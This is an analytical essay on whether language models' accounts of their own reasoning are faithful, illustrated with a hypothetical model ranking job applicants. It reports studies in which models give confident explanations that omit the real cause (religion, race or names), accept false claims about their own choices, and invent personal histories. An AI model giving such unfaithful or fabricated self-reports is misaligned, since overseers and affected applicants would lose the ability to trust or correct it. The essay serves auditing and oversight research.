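Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested newer models on a judgement without a planted hint. Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. The youngest wrote formally about happiness as a concept, and the oldest joked about ice hockey tickets. In July 2026, Lee asked six models to match each answer to its writer. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true ages and asked the model what had led to its guesses. The accuracy and confidence figures in the table come from sessions in which the models had no information about where the texts came from. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 33%.

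| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Explanations that used a word such as "stereotype" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping far more than the other models, although it was the least accurate and most confident of the six. Lee concludes that a model can describe its errors fluently without good judgement. That seems right, but the description may still have been correct. DeepSeek V4 attributed the youngest writer's answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 trials, so it may well have treated formal writing as a sign of age. However, anyone who saw the guesses and the true ages could have reached the same diagnosis, so it is not evidence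 that the model had access to what produced its guesses.

The word count also does not show whether each model was attributing stereotyping to itself. Three texts on one topic are too few to rank models in general, and Lee did not test people on the same task.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the choice-blindness method to comparing chatbot replies, a task that both people and models do to produce preference data for training new models. Fifty people chose the better of two replies and then had to justify their choice. In 200 cases, the screen showed the reply they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen, and they detected only 9% of these switches.

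Wu gave fifteen models a similar task with 200 pairs of replies. After a model chose a reply and gave its reasons, Wu told it that it had chosen the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim in no more than 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%. DeepSeek-V3, for example, criticised one reply as unhelpful and repetitive, but praised the same reply as focused and clear after Wu said the model had chosen it.

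Models have an advantage over the participants in Lund because the models' original answers are still in the text. They can reject the false claim by checking that text, even without access to the reasons for their choice. Wu made this harder by having the models first state their choice without giving reasons. Four models then accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six still rejected nearly every false claim, so not all models depend on having written out their reasons.

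Some models may also accept the claim because they tend to agree with users, much as Moore and Haggard suspected that some human participants kept quiet out of politeness. In another condition, Wu described the models' choices correctly but openly pressed them to change their minds. Thirteen models did so, with a median rate of 91.4%.

### Reports that the text could not have supplied

The best evidence that models have some access to their own workings comes from tests in which the answer does not appear in the conversation. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025) adapted the weight-report method that Morris's team had used with people choosing homes. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly assigned weights for each attribute, then asked the models how much weight they gave to each. The reported weights correlated with the weights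 that actually guided the choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, so they accounted for a little over a quarter of the variation. Further training on examples of accurate reports made the models' reports more accurate.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) confirms that the models did not just guess. Without the special training, the original models gave reports unrelated to the assigned weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01). The trained models also could not have inferred their weights from their choices, because the researchers asked for choices and reports in separate conversations. But training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences along with the preferences. The model could then retrieve this fact without observing how it makes any particular choice, just as a person may know that she has adopted a rule without observing herself apply it. Plunkett and colleagues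 acknowledge this possibility.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried in 2025. He inserted activations representing a concept into a model while it processed unrelated text, then asked the model whether it noticed anything. According to Wu, even the best models detected the inserted concept only about 20% of the time. A correct answer is still informative because the concept did not appear in the text. However, a model that notices something odd in its activations may still not know what normally causes its answers.

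The two abilities may at least be related. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that the parts of a model that detect such anomalies also helped it report signals that arose inside it naturally. The paper also shows that accuracy alone is not enough, because ordinary training taught the model to report a signal correctly without relying on the signal itself. Intervening on the model during training corrected this.

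A model can also learn about itself by reading what it has written. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), later work found that the model's report followed the style of the sentence rather than the actual setting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that models judge their own temperature no better than they judge that of other models. Bem thought people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour in the same way.

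### Comparing a model with an outside observer

Researchers have also adapted the observer comparison by testing whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. The model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour.

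Song and colleagues think similarity explains this advantage. As Lindsey summarises their argument, models predict similar models better than different ones, and every model is most similar to itself. After accounting for similarity, Song and colleagues found no additional advantage. In another test, a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

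Lindsey thinks models do predict themselves better, because the predictor and the model being predicted have learned the same concepts, but he agrees that this does not show any awareness of their own processing. Two siblings raised in the same house might predict each other well for the same reason, without knowing each other's thoughts.

Other comparisons give conflicting results. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a trained model described its own internal procedures better than other trained models did, even when the others were more capable. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* found that, in the tests it examined, a simple linear classifier given only an early numerical representation of the input could do as well as the model. The model's success in those tests is therefore not evidence that it monitored later stages of its processing.

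*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested twelve models from six developers on nine public benchmarks to see how well their descriptions of themselves predicted their behaviour. It found that the descriptions were generic and did not improve in more capable models. Many of the positive results, by contrast, come from models that researchers had trained to report on themselves. These results show what a model can learn to report, but they are a poor guide to an ordinary chatbot's explanations.

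### Explanations that help people predict a model

An explanation can be useful even if it did not come from the process that produced the answer. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people and other language models saw a model's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to a slightly different question, for example about a sports car. Their predictions were more accurate when they also saw the model's explanation. Averaged over conditions, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points when a weaker language model was predicting and 15 when a stronger one was. Explanations written after the answer helped these two models about as much as chains of thought did.

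Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a larger test with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made predictions or decisions about short descriptions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. There were 7,000 pairs of cases in all. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement each explanation delivered:

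gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. To test whether these gains depended on self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows averages for the three best models in each family.

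| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues see the advantage of a model's own explanations over an outsider's as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent, but an outsider's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of the usefulness therefore comes from a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer, as Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted. The rest could come from a model's similarity to itself, as Song and colleagues argue, rather than from access to what caused the answer.

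Explanations can also make predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues classed about 6% to 15% of explanations as highly misleading because they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. Readers could not have known from this explanation that the model would not follow the principle when the researchers swapped the men and women. It then chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions.

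Despite this example, models may not mainly be hiding their biases when they give misleading explanations. In a task about predicting income, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changing their race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues think models mostly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant information. Their tests gave models no obvious incentive to conceal anything, so the results may not apply where a model has one.

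Developers do not yet routinely publish comparable figures on the faithfulness of chains of thought. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI evaluate faithfulness differently, and no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests. Mayne and colleagues add that hint tests become less informative as newer models get harder to mislead with hints.

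### Finding the cause by experiment

Researchers can also look for the cause of a model's answer themselves by editing the question. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour and tests possible explanations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B read a short program containing a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it said the function would return numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. When the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the names were misleading the model.

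Karvonen and colleagues then used thousands of such results to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved even on kinds of questions that were not in their training data. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that the models do any of this by introspection.

### Tools that put activations into words

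If a model's own account of its behaviour is unreliable, an alternative is to use a tool that translates its activations into English. A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, does this with two modified copies of the model. One copy turns an activation into a description, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction.

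Šekrst and Geld argue that this reward favours descriptions that identify an activation, whether or not they explain what it does. A cloakroom ticket similarly identifies a coat without describing it. They compare the problem with human introspection, in which a fluent report can also fail to match the process it is supposed to describe.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how often these descriptions contain invented claims. They used a language model to split each description into separate claims and check them against the text the original model had been given. For four tools that Anthropic had released, 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. One passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but its description contained three invented names instead.

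The descriptions still contained enough information for another model, using them alone, to choose the correct continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained three such tools themselves, the descriptions became more informative but less accurate as the reconstructions improved. A different training method they developed kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the increase in false claims.

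A model's activations may contain plans or guesses that go beyond the text, so a claim about the activations could be true even if the text does not support it. In one of Anthropic's tests, a description suggested that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word in the description to "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and used the difference to alter the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests show a causal connection, but point out that the tests do not establish whether the state is a belief, a plan or something else.

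Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools help in practice. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change another model's behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools for reading activations, including a natural language autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The descriptions usually mentioned both the detail that the edit would change and the behaviour. But where an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated that the detail caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases, so the predictor still had to guess the cause.

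## How to judge an AI system's account of itself

A defender of language models could reply that people would fail many of the same tests. Shoppers praised one of several identical pairs of stockings, and a split-brain patient said he had picked a picture of a shovel because you need one to clean out a chicken shed. If people confabulate too, perhaps a model's invented reasons should not count against it. A sceptic could use the same evidence to argue that we should trust neither people's explanations of themselves nor a model's.

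### The argument from parity

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* argues that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. This is a fair complaint against anyone who rejects a machine for failing to list all the causes of its output, since no employer could do that for their own decisions either. But the fact that people also invent reasons doesn't make a machine's invented reasons better evidence.

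Anyone who excuses a model's explanations because people confabulate too would have to show that the model's explanations are wrong no more often than people's on the same kinds of question. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) uses choice blindness to argue the opposite, that plausible reasons deserve suspicion whoever gives them. Barez and colleagues also treat human confabulation only as a cautionary analogy, and warn against assuming that models think like people.

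The sceptic's version is wrong because self-explanations are not uniformly poor. People can report fairly accurately how much they care about the size of a home, and models have passed some tests whose answers were not in the text. Someone who ignored every self-explanation would lose this information.

Parity also fails because people's stock explanations are at least about people. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times while adjusting the rhythm. A human poet who gave this answer without remembering would often be right, because poets do read their drafts aloud, but Gemini had no means of doing so. Listeners can also judge whether a poet's stock answer is likely because they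 share the poet's psychology, but their knowledge of poets is a poor guide to Gemini.

Models are easier to judge than people in another respect. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, point out that rerunning a case without the biasing information can expose a model's bias in a single decision, while one decision is never enough to establish that a person is biased. We often listen to people's explanations because we have little other evidence, but an employer who uses a model can get better evidence and has less excuse for relying on its explanations.

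### What a model would need for the human benefits

A model's invented reasons might do it some good even if they are poor evidence. But an explanation would have to change the model lastingly to provide the benefit Cushman describes, which is learning from one's own behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan note that a conversation adds to the text a model works from but does not alter the model itself. The added text can have a strong effect. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* reports that in about 99% of cases in the experiment with secret choices, models' later preferences followed whichever option they had happened to pick. But this effect lasts only as long as the text is present, and a model can't learn anything useful from a random pick.

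Developers could make the change last by training a model on its own explanations. Whether this helped would depend on what produced the behaviour, as it does for people. If a model attributed a biased ranking to experience, the training would reinforce a false explanation. A model may also be able to describe a learned tendency without inventing a reason for it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model on examples of insecure code and found that it could then state that its code was insecure.

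The benefit Bortolotti describes requires a self-conception that guides conduct. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) offers a hint that models have one. It found that a model tends to stick to an earlier answer if it sees that answer presented as its own. When the researchers attributed the answer to another model, seeing it made no significant difference: the model changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when it saw the earlier answer and 31.3% when it did not. But treating its own answers differently is far from having an idea of itself as competent, and here it only made the model less likely to change its answer. Better evidence would be that models solve more problems after explaining an earlier choice than after writing the same amount about something else.

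To provide the social benefit, a model's account of itself would have to constrain its later behavior. This can happen within one conversation, but if an employer opens a new conversation for each applicant, the model has no record of what it said about the previous one. Comșa and Shanahan add that a different model could take over a conversation and continue as if it had written the earlier replies, so it is unclear which system the earlier statements would bind. The company that runs the model can make the commitment instead. It can state in every prompt how much experience should count and check the rankings against that rule, which would let applicants hold the company to it.

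### Reports of causes, confidence and experience

"I ranked Tim first for his experience", "I am 80% sure" and "I enjoyed reading his CV" need different checks, even though they look similar.

Researchers can check a model's claim about what caused its answer by editing the input. In one task in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), the model proposes an edit that would change its answer, and the researchers can then test the edit.

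Checking whether a model's confidence is justified requires many answers and a way to mark them. If a model is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 should be right. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models did well on this test when they judged their own answers. A model can pass without knowing how it reached any answer, perhaps by recognising which questions are hard. But its 80% confidence in Tim is difficult to check, because the company will never see how Arya would have done in the job.

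Nobody can check an AI system's reports of experience against known answers. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) argue that when a current model says it is in pain, this is not evidence that it is. Models learn from human writing, which is full of such statements, and the people who rate the models' replies may encourage or discourage these statements. Perez and Long propose training models on questions about themselves that researchers can check, such as whether they can access the internet or which part of the input most influenced an answer. If the models then did well on kinds of checkable questions they had not been trained on, researchers would ask them about pain and desire.

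To find out what looking inward adds, Perez and Long would train a control version only on questions that do not require it, then compare how likely each version is to report a given state. Suppose the main version says that it has desires with probability 0.6 and the control with probability 0.3 (these numbers are invented). The odds ratio is

(0.6 / 0.4) / (0.3 / 0.7) = 3.5.

A ratio above 1 would count in favour of desires, and a ratio below 1 against them. Perez and Long would also look for an internal state that could plausibly be a desire and helps cause the report. They are not confident the method would work, and they accept that the training could alter the states it is meant to reveal.

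Comșa and Shanahan worry that such training could produce a "mysterious" ability whose causes nobody can trace. They count a report as introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the internal state it describes. Gemini's story about its poem fails this test. But they accept a model's correct report of its own temperature setting, because the temperature affected its writing style, which led to the report.

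Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly report a fever, but not by introspection. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to use a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Language models' reports of their sampling temperature do not meet this standard.

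An employer doesn't need the stricter definition, since a correct account of a ranking is useful even if an outsider could have written it. The stricter definition matters much more for reports of experience. A report of pain adds no information if it draws only on what anyone could read. Even a model that met the definition might detect an internal state without feeling it.

### Fluency, confidence and apparent sincerity

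Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested language models on two technical tasks. In compiler optimisation, which makes programs run faster, the models' actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were correct. When the models chose settings for machine learning, their explanations were correct 30 points more often than their actions succeeded. The explanations were coherent in both tasks. Two tasks can't establish a general rule, but the result makes sense, because developers train models to write what people find convincing.

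A confident explanation can be just as uninformative. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one and gave the applicant's debts relative to income as the reason. It approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to doubt it.

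When people are sincere, their accounts tell us what they believe. If a person's private diary matched her story, we would take her to be sincere. A model's written reasoning can match its replies even when both describe a past it never had. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) describes conversations in which users shared a personal experience and invited a model to respond in kind. The model invented a past for itself in about 40% of its turns, claiming, for example, that it had volunteered on a crisis line for young people. The inventions were about as common in its reasoning (39%) as in its replies (36%).

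### A model that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company's model compares Tim's and Arya's CVs, ranks Tim first and cites his experience. The company could test this explanation by swapping only the names, asking another model to guess the reason, or editing the part of the first model's activations that represents gender.

| Test | Result | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the names | Tim's CV wins as often as before | The names made little difference, but nobody has yet tested experience |
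| | Tim's CV wins less often | The name mattered, and the explanation left it out |
| Ask another model | It also guesses experience | An outsider would say the same, whether or not it is true |
| | It guesses something else, which predicts later rankings less well | The original explanation contains information the outsider lacked |
| Neutralise gender | The ranking changes | Gender probably contributed, unless the edit did other damage |
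| | The ranking stays the same | Gender did not matter, or the edit missed it |

The company should run each version many times, because rankings can vary by chance. Suppose Tim's CV wins 80 of 100 runs under his own name and 60 of 100 under Arya's. The name made a 20-point difference, but the CV still usually wins, so its contents matter too. To test whether experience matters, the company has to change the years of experience and keep the names the same. If that also changes the ranking, the model's explanation was incomplete rather than false.

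In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) varied the names on CVs and found differences of up to 12% in how often models recommended an interview. The models favoured Black and female applicants. Changing the name reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Models do sometimes mention such influences. Arcuschin and colleagues excluded many factors from their list of hidden biases because the models had cited those factors in more than 30% of the decisions that the factors reversed.

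A reassuring result may not hold outside the test. Karvonen and Marks found a gap of only 2% between Black and white applicants when they gave the model Mistral Small a simple prompt. The gap rose to 11% when they added a real company's name, location and description of its culture. A company that screens applicants with a model therefore has to test the prompt it actually uses.

To find out how the model would have ranked the applicants without their names, the company will get a much better answer by removing the names and running the model again than by asking it, although other details, such as a college, can still suggest an applicant's race or gender. Christian and Mazor tested how well asking works, using yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans and promotions. They measured how far each answer was from the one the model gave when it really had no information about race or gender,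 using the log-odds of "yes" against "no". Given that information, GPT-4.1 was off by 3.85 on average when it simply decided, and by 9.24 when it tried to answer as if it didn't know.

The name may also affect the ranking by changing how the model describes the experience. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) analysed nearly a million CV summaries written by models and found that names mainly affected the evaluative language, which then influenced later decisions. This resembles Sandis's example of Frank, whose bias made Arno seem the faster typist. Tim's experience could be the model's reason for preferring him, and his name could have caused the model to have that reason. To check, the company could keep the summaries fixed and swap the names just before the model ranks the applicants. If the ranking no longer changes, the name affected it through the summaries.

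When the company asks another model to explain the ranking, it should use both models' explanations to predict how the ranking will change after new edits to the CVs. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the objection that better predictions from the original model's explanation may only reflect differences between the models. The company should therefore also ask a fresh copy of the original model, and present the ranking as another system's work. If the copy's explanation predicts the new rankings equally well, the original explanation probably depends little on the model having made the ranking.

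Karvonen and Marks show how to edit the activations. They averaged a model's activations for texts about men and for texts about women, and used the difference to find a direction, *u*, that represents gender. They then moved each activation, *v*, to the midpoint between the two groups, *b*, along that direction:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

If men average 3 on this scale and women 1, the midpoint is 2. An activation that measures 3.4 for Tim's CV is changed to measure 2, and the rest of the activation stays the same. Doing this for both race and gender reduced the gaps between groups to less than 2.5%, and usually less than 1%.

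The edit also made one model, Gemma 3 12B, 3.7 points worse on a test of general knowledge, so a changed ranking could be due to damage. The company can check for this by making an edit of the same size in a random direction. It should also neutralise the direction that represents experience. If Tim still wins just as easily, his experience probably had little to do with his ranking. Companies that rent a model usually don't have the access to its activations that these edits require, but they can still swap the names.
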